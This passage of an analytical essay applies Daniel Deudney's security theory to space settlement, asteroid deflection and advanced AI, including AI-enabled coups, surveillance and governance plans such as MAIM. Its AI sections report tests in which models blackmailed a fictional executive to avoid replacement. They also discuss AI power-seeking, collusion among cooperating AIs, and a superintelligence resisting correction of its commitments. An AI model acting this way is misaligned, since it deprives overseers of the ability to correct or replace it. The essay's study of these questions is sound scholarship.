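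He points to the years from 1945 to 1949, when he thinks the American nuclear monopoly repeatedly forced the Soviet Union to back down. The record is mixed. Stalin withdrew from northern Iran in 1946, but Czech communists seized power with his support in 1948, and he began the Berlin blockade a few months later. Today's weapons are far more destructive, so a monopoly might now give its holder more leverage, but it might not last long enough to be useful if other members could rebuild their own weapons.

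No inspection system can remove the need for trust, because better instruments help only when governments are willing to accept the results. In March 2003 international inspectors reported they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and Britain invaded later that month, partly because they did not believe Iraq had disarmed, and found no such programme.

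The third premise is weaker than it looks, because a monopoly of weapons does not guarantee control over them. During the attempted coup of August 1991, plotters in Moscow isolated Gorbachev for three days and cut him off from his nuclear command equipment. A world state would remove some of the fear between governments, but its leaders would have to worry about disloyal generals and about regions that hid weapons in case they wanted to secede.

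The conclusion follows only if success requires permanent certainty. Deudney's union could not provide that, but it might still be safer than thousands of warheads ready for use. The political obstacle Craig identifies is real, but it is even greater for his own proposal, because governments that will not let foreigners count their warheads are unlikely to submit to a world authority strong enough to defeat them.

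## The case against rapid space expansion

Deudney's claim that a world government could manage without a large army depends on everyone living on Earth. A settlement on Mars that could attack Earth would be a foreign power, so people on Earth would have the usual reasons to arm and accept stronger rulers. In his 2016 interview, Deudney said people should be glad that large-scale settlement is not yet feasible. He compared cheaper access to space with cheaper uranium enrichment because he saw both as progress towards something nobody should want.

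He makes the full argument in *Dark Skies* (2020). The book derives twelve propositions from his theory of geography and weapons and applies them to a future solar system with several inhabited worlds, which he calls a solar archipelago. He expects that there will be anarchy among these worlds, that attack will be much easier than defence, and that people living in such different places will grow apart. Earth's strong gravity would put it at a disadvantage. A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres a second to escape Earth but only 5 to escape Mars, so leaving Earth takes about five times as much energy per kilogram.

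This fits awkwardly with Deudney's own view that the speed of violence matters as much as its volume. Mars is never closer than about 55 million kilometres, and spacecraft usually take more than six months to get there. An attack between Mars and Earth would therefore allow much more warning than one between Paris and Vienna did in 1650. The theory gives more reason to worry about weapons in Earth orbit, which could strike within an hour or so.

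### Missiles, settlements and satellites

Deudney sorts space projects by purpose, as McKenna (2021) explains in *In Search of Global Security*. Military projects aim to fight from space or control it. Settlement projects include colonies, asteroid mining and giant structures in orbit. Earth-serving projects include satellites that monitor the climate and check arms agreements, joint scientific missions, and protection against asteroids. Deudney wants to expand only the Earth-serving projects.

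Deudney counts ballistic missiles as a space programme because they spend most of their flight above the atmosphere, and he regards them as the largest so far. Boston Review quotes him calling them "the quintessential space weapon". He concludes that going into space has mainly made nuclear war more likely, and that the treaties limiting missiles have been the most useful space programme.

Bleddyn Bowen, a scholar of space warfare, replies that nobody calls an arrow an air weapon just because it flies through the air. He adds that states can deliver nuclear bombs in other ways, and that satellites also make deterrence more stable by warning of launches. In *Not so dark skies* (The Space Review, 2020), Al Globus of the National Space Society compares blaming settlement for missiles to blaming the car industry for tanks. Deudney has some historical support, since the rocket that launched the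 first satellite in 1957 was a modified Soviet missile. But giving up Mars would not remove any missiles, so this part of the book adds little to the case against settlement.

Deudney's objection to military control of space is more closely tied to his theory. In *Astropolitik* (2002), the American strategist Everett Dolman proposed that the United States station weapons in low orbit and decide who may pass. Dolman trusted American checks and balances to prevent abuse. But those checks protect Americans, and other countries would have no way to restrain a state that controlled orbit. Such control would therefore be hierarchy in Deudney's sense. Deudney also expects rivals to disrupt such a system or build their own. McKenna is more sympathetic to Dolman but agrees that the attempt could bring the great powers close to war.

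### Six dangers of settlement

*Dark Skies* lists six dangers and rates how bad each could be. "Existential" means that it could end humanity.

| Danger | Deudney's name for it | His rating |
|---|---|---|
| War among worlds | Malefic geopolitics | Catastrophic |
| Diverted asteroids | Natural threat amplification | Catastrophic |
| Loss of existing restraints | Restraint reversal | Serious |
| Centralised rule on Earth | Hierarchy enablement | Serious |
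| New human species | Alien generation | Existential |
| Unknown dangers | Monster multiplication | Existential |

War among worlds could begin with ordinary rivalry over resources and positions. Analysts already simulate conflicts with China over ice in the Moon's permanently dark craters. Deudney expects such disputes to draw in the governments behind the settlers, and he expects sympathy between worlds to weaken as their cultures diverge. Globus replies that space has so much energy and material that wars over resources would make little sense, and that people in fragile habitats would avoid provoking anyone. His argument about abundance is plausible for the solar system as a whole but less so for its best sites, which are few.

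A hostile settlement would also make it harder for states on Earth to keep the limits they had accepted among themselves. Members of a nuclear union, for example, could hardly stay disarmed while Mars kept nuclear weapons. Deudney expects similar pressure on the Outer Space Treaty and on limits to other technologies, including AI. Globus answers that nobody can predict the fate of treaties centuries ahead. This is true, but it is an equally strong objection to confident predictions of what settlement would achieve.

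Centralised rule on Earth could arise in several ways. One state might dominate the others from orbit. A giant structure built to supply solar power could double as a weapon, giving its operators power over everyone below. A threat from another world could lead people on Earth to unite under a strong military government. Globus objects that twentieth-century totalitarian states faced no greater threats than countries that stayed free, and that North and South Korea developed very differently in similar circumstances. He is right that danger does not determine the form of government. However, the Soviet Union does not support his argument well, since it emerged from a civil war in which foreign armies intervened.

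Deudney expects space settlements to be despotic, because whoever controls the air and water controls everyone. He argues that ships are never democracies. An online *Book review* offers eighteenth-century pirate ships as a counterexample. But pirates who disliked their captain could leave at the next port, an option settlers on Mars would not have. Bowen disagrees with Deudney about extinction but finds tyranny in space "all too plausible".

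Settlers might eventually become separate species, especially if they used genetic engineering. Deudney thinks this would remove a major restraint on biological weapons, because an attacker could use a germ harmless to its own people. Globus replies that natural speciation is very slow and that people could alter their genes on Earth too. Deudney also treats the replacement of humans by altered descendants as a kind of extinction. Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, calls this one of the book's weakest arguments, since such descendants could still have lives well worth living. This objection is reasonable, but it does not address the worry about biological war.

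Finally, Deudney worries that more worlds would mean more groups developing dangerous technologies, some with unforeseeable effects. Globus observes that the same could have been said of flint arrowheads. The argument applies to every invention, so it counts for little against space expansion, although a distant colony would be unusually hard to inspect.

### Deflecting an asteroid, or aiming one

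The method for deflecting an asteroid away from Earth could also be used to turn a near miss into a hit. Earth travels its own diameter in about seven minutes, so an asteroid on course to hit it will miss if it arrives several minutes early or late. Changing the asteroid's speed by about one centimetre a second, ten years ahead, can be enough. NASA tested the method in September 2022 by crashing a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across.

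Deudney (2023), in *The Dawn of the Age of DART*, compares NASA's 2022 asteroid deflection test with the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in 1942. Technology that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also direct one toward it, a problem the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro had called the deflection dilemma. They argued that deliberate misuse was more likely than the natural impacts the technology would prevent.

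NASA's rounded averages show how rare those impacts are:

| Asteroid diameter | Average time between impacts | Chance per century | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 metres | 20,000 years | 1 in 200 | A city or region |
| 1 kilometre | 700,000 years | 1 in 7,000 | Worldwide climate effects |
| 10 kilometres | 100 million years | 1 in 1 million | Mass extinction |

The present risk from the larger asteroids is even lower, because astronomers have found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none is on course to hit Earth in the next century. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an impact by an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide at about 1 in 120,000 over that period. Even a system that removed all of this risk would do more harm than good if it created a greater chance of a deliberate impact of the same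 size.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of misuse, but even a very small chance could exceed the risk from natural impacts. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent, and states are a thousand times less likely to start an asteroid attack. The risk of an attack would then be one in a million a year, or about 1 in 10,000 a century, which is twelve times Ord's figure for natural impacts.

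The real chance is probably much lower, at least for now. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* points out that an attacker has to make the asteroid hit Earth, while a defender only has to make it miss. The attack would take months or years, during which other states could see the asteroid coming and push it away. The paper also cites a RAND study finding that an attacker who waited a month or two could usually find an asteroid with the force of a nuclear weapon. But a state able to divert the asteroid could build nuclear weapons more cheaply. Larger asteroids seldom come close enough to be useful. Apophis, which is about 340 metres wide, will pass about 32,000 kilometres above Earth on 13 April 2029. An asteroid of that size comes so near only once in several thousand years.

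Deudney accepts that states on Earth have little reason to attack each other with asteroids, because a large impact would ruin the attacker's own climate. He thinks the serious danger begins with colonies on Mars or the asteroids. Colonists could devastate Earth without harming themselves, and they might routinely move asteroids for mining. Globus, however, expects mining companies to process asteroids where they are and ship only the refined products. Founders Pledge agrees that settlement could raise the risk but thinks such an advanced society would have better weapons, such as powerful lasers.

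In *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, the philosopher Tony Milligan (2024) suggests that the danger may peak and then pass, since the technology needed for an attack can also stop one. This seems right about asteroids but does not settle the larger dispute. Globus thinks that war, broken treaties and centralised rule become less likely if asteroids make poor weapons. Yet he thinks they make poor weapons mainly because nuclear weapons are better, and a hostile settlement could build those.

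### What Deudney recommends instead

Deudney would reverse some space activities, regulate others and give up the rest. *An Inflection Point for Space* (Perkovich, 2022) reports that he wants states to dismantle all nuclear-armed ballistic missiles and prevent the deployment of orbiting weapons that could attack objects in space. He also wants them to give up large structures in orbit and colonies on other worlds, use more satellites to monitor dangers on Earth, and carry out more joint scientific missions.

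Deudney would have a consortium of the main spacefaring states develop and test asteroid-redirection technology together, and no state or company would be allowed to redirect asteroids on its own. Sagan thought a world government should come first, but Deudney considers the consortium sufficient. The New Atlantis observes that the friction of joint decisions would make misuse less likely, which is how negarchy is supposed to work. It also warns that the consortium could exploit its monopoly in a crisis. McKenna objects that a member could still leave and use what it had learned.

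Deudney wants to delay settlement for "at least several centuries", until people have learned to control nuclear weapons and look after their own planet. He concedes that humanity must eventually leave Earth to survive, because the ageing Sun will make the planet uninhabitable. But this is hundreds of millions of years away, so a 500-year delay would use about a millionth of the time available.

Deudney opposes even a small colony on Mars and compares it to the first cancer cell in a body, which is dangerous because of what it will become. The New Atlantis replies that English colonists in America took about 150 years to rebel, and that a Martian colony would probably take much longer. It questions how far ahead today's governments can sensibly plan. A base that depended on supplies from Earth could not threaten anyone, so governments would have time to agree on rules. Deudney answers that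 large-scale expansion would be very difficult to stop once it began.

### Insurance for whom?

Globus's most important criticism is that *Dark Skies* never compares a future with space settlements to one without them. People on Earth already face nuclear war, pandemics, supervolcanoes and asteroids. He argues that settlements could survive most of these disasters and then help repopulate Earth. He also complains that Deudney quantifies nothing, though Globus himself does not estimate how much safer settlements would make humanity.

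Deudney answers the insurance argument in his 2023 article, writing that humanity's eggs would no longer be in one basket, but that the means to smash them would be widely available. Moreover, a settlement is useful as insurance only once it can survive without Earth, and by then it may be independent enough to become an enemy.

The disagreement is partly about whom settlement should protect. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a disaster killing everyone on Earth is 1 per cent a century, and that settlements raise it to 1.5 per cent but would survive four out of five such disasters. The chance of human extinction then falls from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent, but the danger to people on Earth rises by half. Ćirković (2026), in *We the Living*, defends judging settlement by its value to the species. Deudney also cares about the species, but a theory of security has to include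 the danger to people on Earth too.

### Federal government in space

Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist in London, accepts much of Deudney's warning. He thinks that if worlds remained in anarchy, a deliberate asteroid strike would be more likely over the next few centuries than a natural impact large enough to destroy civilisation. But he proposes a federal world government that would include new settlements from the start. He argues that federations can cover great distances, as the United States does with Hawaii. A radio message reaches Mars in 3 to 22 minutes, whereas news took days or weeks to cross the United States in 1787.

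Deudney rejects this idea in *Dark Skies*, comparing it with the failed attempts to federate the British Empire in the late nineteenth century. The comparison gives his argument too little support, because Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have not fought one another despite never forming a federation. A better reply is that fast messages do not give distant members much practical control over one another, since inspectors would still need months to reach Mars. Crawford's plan also needs a world federation before the settlements become independent, and nobody has begun to build one.

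### Could people agree to stay?

Bowen considers Deudney's reasoning logically sound but too pessimistic about extinction. He thinks humanity can already destroy itself and that living in space would not change this. He also sees no "iron law" about how people would govern the solar system. Finally, he doubts that cooperation in space makes rivals friendlier. American and Soviet crews docked their spacecraft in 1975 because relations had already improved. This is a serious problem for Deudney's proposed joint missions, though they could still help preserve good relations.

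Milligan doubts that governments would give up space settlement, since they have kept nuclear weapons despite the danger. Deudney answers in the book that nobody should regard something so difficult and dangerous as inevitable. He has a point, because nuclear weapons gave their owners immediate military power, while a Mars colony would cost a great deal and offer little in return for decades. States have also not built large, permanent civilian colonies in Antarctica, although several keep research stations there.

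Milligan adds that giving up large projects would weaken planetary science, which helps people understand climate change. He overstates this link by suggesting that scientists recognised Earth's greenhouse effect because they had found one on Venus. John Tyndall had already shown in 1859 that water vapour and carbon dioxide trap heat. Robot probes have also done nearly all the exploration of other planets, and Deudney would keep sending them.

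Fenwick raises the problem most relevant to republican security theory. Keeping everyone on Earth for centuries might require a great deal of coercion, and fear of extinction could become an excuse for oppression. This resembles Craig's objection to the nuclear union. But nobody could build a large colony in secret, so banning large colonies would require far less intrusive policing than banning nuclear weapons. Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* accepts that monitoring would be fairly easy but asks what other countries would do if a great power broke the rules.

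### Settlement plans and space weapons in late 2026

Space settlement remains a distant prospect. In Living on Earth's *A City on Mars and the Perils of Settling Space*, from January 2026, the writer Kelly Weinersmith describes Elon Musk's hope to have a million people on Mars within 20 to 30 years. The next month Musk said his company SpaceX had shifted its focus to a city on the Moon, which it might build in less than ten years. NASA also has a concept for a base near the Moon's south pole. But nobody has stayed on another world for longer than about three days, the length of the last Apollo crew's stay on the Moon in 1972.

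Some of the political problems have already appeared. Weinersmith points out that the terms of service for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, deny that governments on Earth will have authority over Mars. This conflicts with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. The treaty also forbids countries from claiming territory there.

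Space weapons are a more immediate concern. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in a test, leaving at least 1,500 pieces of debris. In 2025 the head of US Space Command, General Stephen Whiting, said that "we need orbital interceptors" (Thresher and Cross, *The Cosmic Precipice*). The Trump administration's planned Golden Dome missile defence would put interceptor rockets on a vast network of satellites. Zubrin argues in *The Folly of Golden Dome* (2026) that an enemy could disable them with an electromagnetic pulse. According to documents that journalists published in July 2026, Chinese and Russian researchers met secretly in November 2023 to plan weapons against Starlink (*Two futures on the Moon*, The Space Review). These developments support Deudney's prediction that an attempt to dominate orbit would lead rivals to prepare attacks on the satellites.

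The Outer Space Treaty does little to stop this. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but not conventional weapons, and it does not cover missiles that only pass through space. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned missile defences based in space, is no longer in force. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit is also under strain. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. That April Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. Any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice, though none has done so.

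## Advanced AI as a threat of both anarchy and hierarchy

Deudney has written much less about artificial intelligence than about nuclear weapons or space. In *Dark Skies*, he objects to AI, nanotechnology and genetic modification, and calls their supporters Promethean. Fenwick notes that the book mentions the risks of advanced AI but spends little time on them. Its most specific claim about AI is that space settlement would add to the danger, because nobody on Earth could stop a distant colony from building an unsafe system. In the 2024 chapter, Deudney warns that states are rapidly developing weapons for cyberspace but does not discuss AI, and he appears not to have published a fuller treatment since. Applications of his theory to AI are therefore mostly other people's work, or inferences from his premises that he might not accept.

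The political scientist Nathan Sears came closest to making this extension. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, he built on historical security materialism to argue that war and the balance of power can no longer protect anyone once people have several ways to destroy civilisation. His dissertation, summarised in the obituary *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, compares AI since 2014 with the attempt to control atomic energy in the 1940s and the 1972 ban on biological weapons. He concluded that the great powers act together against a common threat only when they fear it more than they fear each other.

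This helps explain why governments have done so little about nuclear danger, something Lewis-Jones thought neither Craig nor Deudney had explained. The explanation is hard to test, however, because scholars often have to infer leaders' fears from their actions. In *Existential security*, Hobson (2023) raises a different concern, asking whether Sears's approach would protect humanity or globalise power.

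### AI and violence interdependence

The United States and Russia can already destroy each other, so AI can hardly intensify violence interdependence between them. It could change more by giving small states and terrorist groups destructive power they have never had. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) asks which effect would matter more. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most intellectual tasks.

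**Cyberattacks.** In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. This was spying, not violence in Deudney's sense. Cyberattacks have seldom killed anyone, though a hospital trust in London found that one in 2024 had contributed to a patient's death by delaying a blood test. Attacks on power or water supplies could kill many more. AI also helps defenders. In an American government contest that ended in August 2025, AI systems found most of the flaws the organisers had planted in software, and repaired most of those they found.

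**Biological weapons.** The newsletter *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?* reports a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that AI could be the "ultimate force multiplier" for malicious actors, partly by making biological weapons easier to develop. In April 2025 researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model answered difficult questions about laboratory virology better than 94 per cent of the expert virologists they tested. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of practical work, in which 153 novices attempted the laboratory steps for making a virus. About 5 per cent of those with AI help completed the main steps, compared with 7 per cent of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. Models have improved a great deal since then.

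**Autonomous forces.** On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The drones destroyed or damaged bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. People piloted them remotely, and Ukrainian officials said software could take over if the signal failed. Drones that needed no pilots would let a government or a well-funded group attack many more places at once.

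Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argue that AI threatens to invalidate the assumptions behind American defence. They have an institutional interest in this conclusion, since they also want to adapt the national laboratories to meet the threat. But faster research could plainly upset a balance between rivals. Suppose AI makes one state's weapons research ten times as fast, and its rival gets the same technology six months later. By then the first state has done five years' work at the old pace and its rival six months', a lead of four and a half years. The real lead would probably be smaller, because building and testing weapons would still take time. Even so, mutual restraint depends on no state being able to gain a decisive lead, and AI could make such leads more likely.

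Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, writing in Lawfare in March 2025, doubt that the winner of a race to AGI would rule the world. If AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the loser can still retaliate. If AGI undermines deterrence, for example by finding hidden submarines, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because a state that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act before that happens. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that AI must never replace human judgement in decisions to launch nuclear weapons (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). This narrow agreement would not stop either country from using AI to look for the other's submarines.

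These cases suggest that distance and lack of expertise protect people less than they used to, as Deudney predicts in his third premise, though none involves destruction on a nuclear scale. The case for his second premise, that anarchy then becomes intolerable, is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons because it is not yet clear whether AI will help attackers more than defenders.

### Ruling without cooperation

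The philosopher David Hume observed in 1741 that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers depend on opinion. Even a despot needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will carry out orders and workers who will keep the economy running. On 3 December 2024 the president of South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Within about three hours, legislators had got inside and voted to end it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

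AI could remove this restraint by doing the work of people who might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes several ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. A company executive could secretly train a model to serve his interests, and that model could pass its loyalty to later models it helped build, including those in military systems. A small group might also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into opponents' computers. The army would not have to be fully automated, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

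Suppose, using invented numbers, that a coup needs 100 officers and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If AI replaces 95 of them, that chance rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Real officers influence one another, so the first figure is probably too low. Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders, but copies of the same model would tend to make the same decision, so a thousand copies would be a much weaker safeguard than a thousand people.

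Surveillance also used to require many people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and even more informers. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) expect AGI to let governments follow individuals and predict threats in far more detail than they can now. They also cite an argument that factory employment helped democracy by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. If so, automation could take away some of the power workers gained from industry. Carvalho (2025) describes an extreme scenario in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but considers it unlikely.

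Some writers argue that even an aligned superintelligence would end the balance of power on which liberal democracy depends. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person, and an aligned one does what its controllers intend. If the head of a government project had such a system and it could defeat the army, neither the president nor the legislature could make him give it up, so constitutional government would survive only as long as he wanted it to.

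Those who make this argument see two possible ways to avoid this danger. Progress might be slow enough, and control of AI spread widely enough, that no new system could overpower all the existing ones. This would keep a balance, but if the balance were between states, they would remain in anarchy, racing to build better systems. Alternatively, the superintelligence might be committed to refusing orders that violated people's liberties. It would have to resist attempts to change that commitment, so people might be unable to correct a mistake in how they had built it. The commitment, like the good intentions of Frederick II of Prussia, would also not count as a restraint in Deudney's sense.

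The argument depends on one system becoming strong enough to defeat everyone else. A less capable system could help someone seize power in one country, as Davidson and his co-authors fear, but other countries could still resist.

### Bostrom's urn and the narrow corridor

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been harmless or mixed in their effects, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, governments cannot reliably prevent crimes or solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that some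 would cause mass destruction if they could.

One of Bostrom's examples is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. Governments could survive this only by preventing nearly every attempt. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI and human monitors watch for signs of bomb-making. Other black balls would threaten the world through states rather than individuals, and would require stronger global governance. Bostrom recognises that such powers could serve a tyrant and does not recommend building the surveillance system now.

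Bostrom and Deudney agree that destructive technology can make anarchy intolerable. But Bostrom treats tyranny mainly as a risk to weigh against the benefits of control, while Deudney considers an unrestrained government itself a failure of security. Bostrom's example is also a serious problem for Deudney, whose union restrains governments. If AI let any small group make a weapon of mass destruction, every member would have to watch its own population closely, even if the members restrained one another well. Deudney acknowledges a milder form of this problem when he writes that efforts to stop nuclear terrorism have "liberty fallout".

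The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe liberty as a narrow corridor between two kinds of state, which they name after Hobbes's Leviathan. An absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order, and a despotic one is too strong for society to control. Bullock and colleagues think AGI could push a country out of the corridor, either toward a despotic Leviathan by strengthening state surveillance or toward an absent one by giving private groups more power than the state.

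Hammond had already described this choice in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). He imagines that everyone suddenly gets glasses that let them see through walls and clothes. People could give up on privacy, line their walls with material that blocks the glasses, or create an authority to inspect everyone's glasses. An agreement to leave the glasses off would not hold, since each person would gain by cheating. He thinks AI could lead to a global surveillance state or to the collapse of existing states.

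In the second part of the series for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond prefers a third path, which he illustrates by contrasting Switzerland with Afghanistan. Both are mountainous and hard to rule from the centre, but Swiss federalism combines local autonomy with the rule of law. He expects AI to weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society, because companies adopt it faster and are not bound by constitutional limits on state surveillance.

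This third path resembles negarchy, but the corridor concerns the balance between one state and its own society. A country could stay in the corridor and still face a rival with better autonomous weapons. Deudney's theory adds this outside danger, which may push the country towards despotism by giving its government a reason to concentrate control of AI. Hammond is also less hopeful than Deudney about loose unions, arguing that small, competing jurisdictions would tend to merge as stronger ones conquered their neighbours, much as European states did.

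### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Officials and scholars often compare AI with nuclear weapons. *AI and Global Security* (2026) calls for someone of Henry Kissinger's breadth to write about AI, as he did about nuclear strategy in the 1950s. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* asks how appropriate the comparison is.

AI is software, so a finished model, unlike a nuclear weapon, contains no rare material for inspectors to count. Training the most capable AI does need scarce equipment, since only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips. But anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it, and a developer that has published one cannot take it back. The premise that technology exposes people to one another still holds, and may hold more strongly as copies spread. Deudney also expects that members could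 account for nearly all the dangerous material, but for AI this is true only of large computing centres. His longer fuse would be even harder to achieve, because a state that had deleted a model could restore a hidden copy in hours, while rebuilding a warhead would take weeks.

**AI has great civilian value.** A country that dismantles its warheads loses little that its citizens use, but one that gave up advanced AI would lose a tool for medical research and much else. Civilian technology can also change which countries can conquer others. The historian Daniel Headrick showed in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that steamships and quinine, a treatment for malaria, helped Europeans take control of much of Africa. States therefore still need common restraints on AI, but a union that works mainly by prohibition would have to distinguish dangerous AI from useful AI, and the same model may be both.

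Sears classed China, Russia and the United States as great powers because of their capacity to threaten humanity through nuclear war, climate change or AI. He considered only states, but companies build advanced AI, and one might someday have a comparable capacity. Corporate rule has a precedent in the East India Company, which governed much of India in the early nineteenth century with an army of some 200,000 men. Deudney's argument about hierarchy also applies to companies, because it matters little to people under an unrestrained power whether a president or a chief executive holds it.

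Companies can also restrain governments. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful military use of its models. The company refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon moved to label it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI soon reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits. A company's refusal is therefore a weak restraint unless its competitors also refuse, and voters have no direct say in which uses it refuses.

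**AI may act by itself.** Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the argument that advanced AI is likely to seek power to achieve its goals. There is some experimental evidence of this. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several developers sometimes blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The situations were artificial and left the models few other options, so the tests do not show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

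Deudney treats technology as part of the material context in which people and states act, but advanced AI would itself be an actor. This difference weakens his theory the most. His basic claim still holds, because an unrestrained AI able to kill people would threaten them as an unrestrained ruler does. But his reasons for expecting restraint to work are less secure, because they rest on every state's interest in physical survival. An AI might not need food or fear prison, and it might value its goals more than its survival.

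*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) warns that AI agents pursuing different goals could fall into something like Hobbes's state of nature. It proposes an AI Leviathan, in which cooperating AIs would restrain selfish ones, but acknowledges that the cooperating AIs might collude or concentrate power. The proposal has the same weakness as Hobbes's remedy. If the cooperating AIs were strong enough to defeat every dangerous system, people would need a way to restrain them but might have nothing strong enough to do so.

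## Restraining AI powers without a world government

Plans for controlling advanced AI mostly deal with which systems to forbid or who should build them first. Republican security theory suggests judging each plan by who restrains whom and whether anyone ends up unrestrained. A plan that stops a race between states can still fail this test if it leaves one government, company or committee with a system that nobody else can check.

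### When the first project becomes a government

The first project to build AGI might turn into a world government without anyone having planned it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the argument roughly as follows:

1. If developers can make an AGI do what they intend, they have to decide whose instructions it follows. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board.
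2. The AGI speeds up AI research so much that the project has superintelligence well before anyone else.
3. The project could then automate nearly the whole economy, build an army quickly, disarm other states without bloodshed and stop rivals from catching up.
4. Everyone else keeps only as much power as the project chooses to leave them.

The second step is the doubtful one, and Forethought admits that nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such progress would be. A private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government could watch it and take it over. Other countries might restrain a government's project by threatening war or withholding parts of the chip supply chain.

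Forethought would prefer a coalition of democratic governments to a company or a single state. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, so that a country with AGI could not gain more by multiplying its population, perhaps with digital citizens. The shares would differ in size, because with one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The coalition would govern for a limited term and then renegotiate. Countries outside it would receive large benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty.

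An AI project is safer when several governments have real control over it than when one chief executive does. But votes restrain a member only if it cannot ignore them, and the country that hosts the project's computers might be able to ignore them. A similar problem arose in the league of Greek cities that Athens led against Persia from 478 BC. Many of the allies paid money instead of supplying ships, so Athens came to own most of the fleet. When Naxos tried to leave the league, Athens besieged it.

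The limited term has a similar weakness. Forethought's model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began in 1964 under interim rules, with an American company holding 61 per cent of the votes. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped any member's share at 40 per cent. The Americans needed foreign partners and customers throughout, but a project with superintelligence might not need anyone else by the time its term ended.

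People outside the coalition would be in an even worse position. Forethought argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while including the rest of humanity adds only about one more. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the coalition. These are reasons to worry about a global vote, but they don't make anyone outside the coalition safer. Andrew Jackson's accountability to white voters, for example, gave the Cherokee very little security.

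### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rival states to stop such a project before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would spy on one another's laboratories and warn a rival whose work alarmed them. If the rival carried on, they would attack its computers, first with software and, as a last resort, with missiles. The activity they most want to deter is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. A government that expected others to wreck such a project would have less reason to start one.

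The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to act before anyone has won, rather than to retaliate afterwards. To make the standoff safer, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, inspections and perhaps jointly controlled off-switches. They do not expect the standoff to last indefinitely.

In Deudney's terms, MAIM is balancing, not co-binding. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja 2025) itself describes sabotage threats as an effort to "maintain some balance of power". Each state judges for itself what counts as a threat and keeps its own means of attack. Countries such as Kenya, which could not sabotage an American or Chinese project, would have no say. A government could also use AI to crush opposition at home without provoking sabotage, as long as it did not pull too far ahead of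 its rivals. With joint off-switches, by contrast, both sides would agree beforehand to give each other a veto over their projects.

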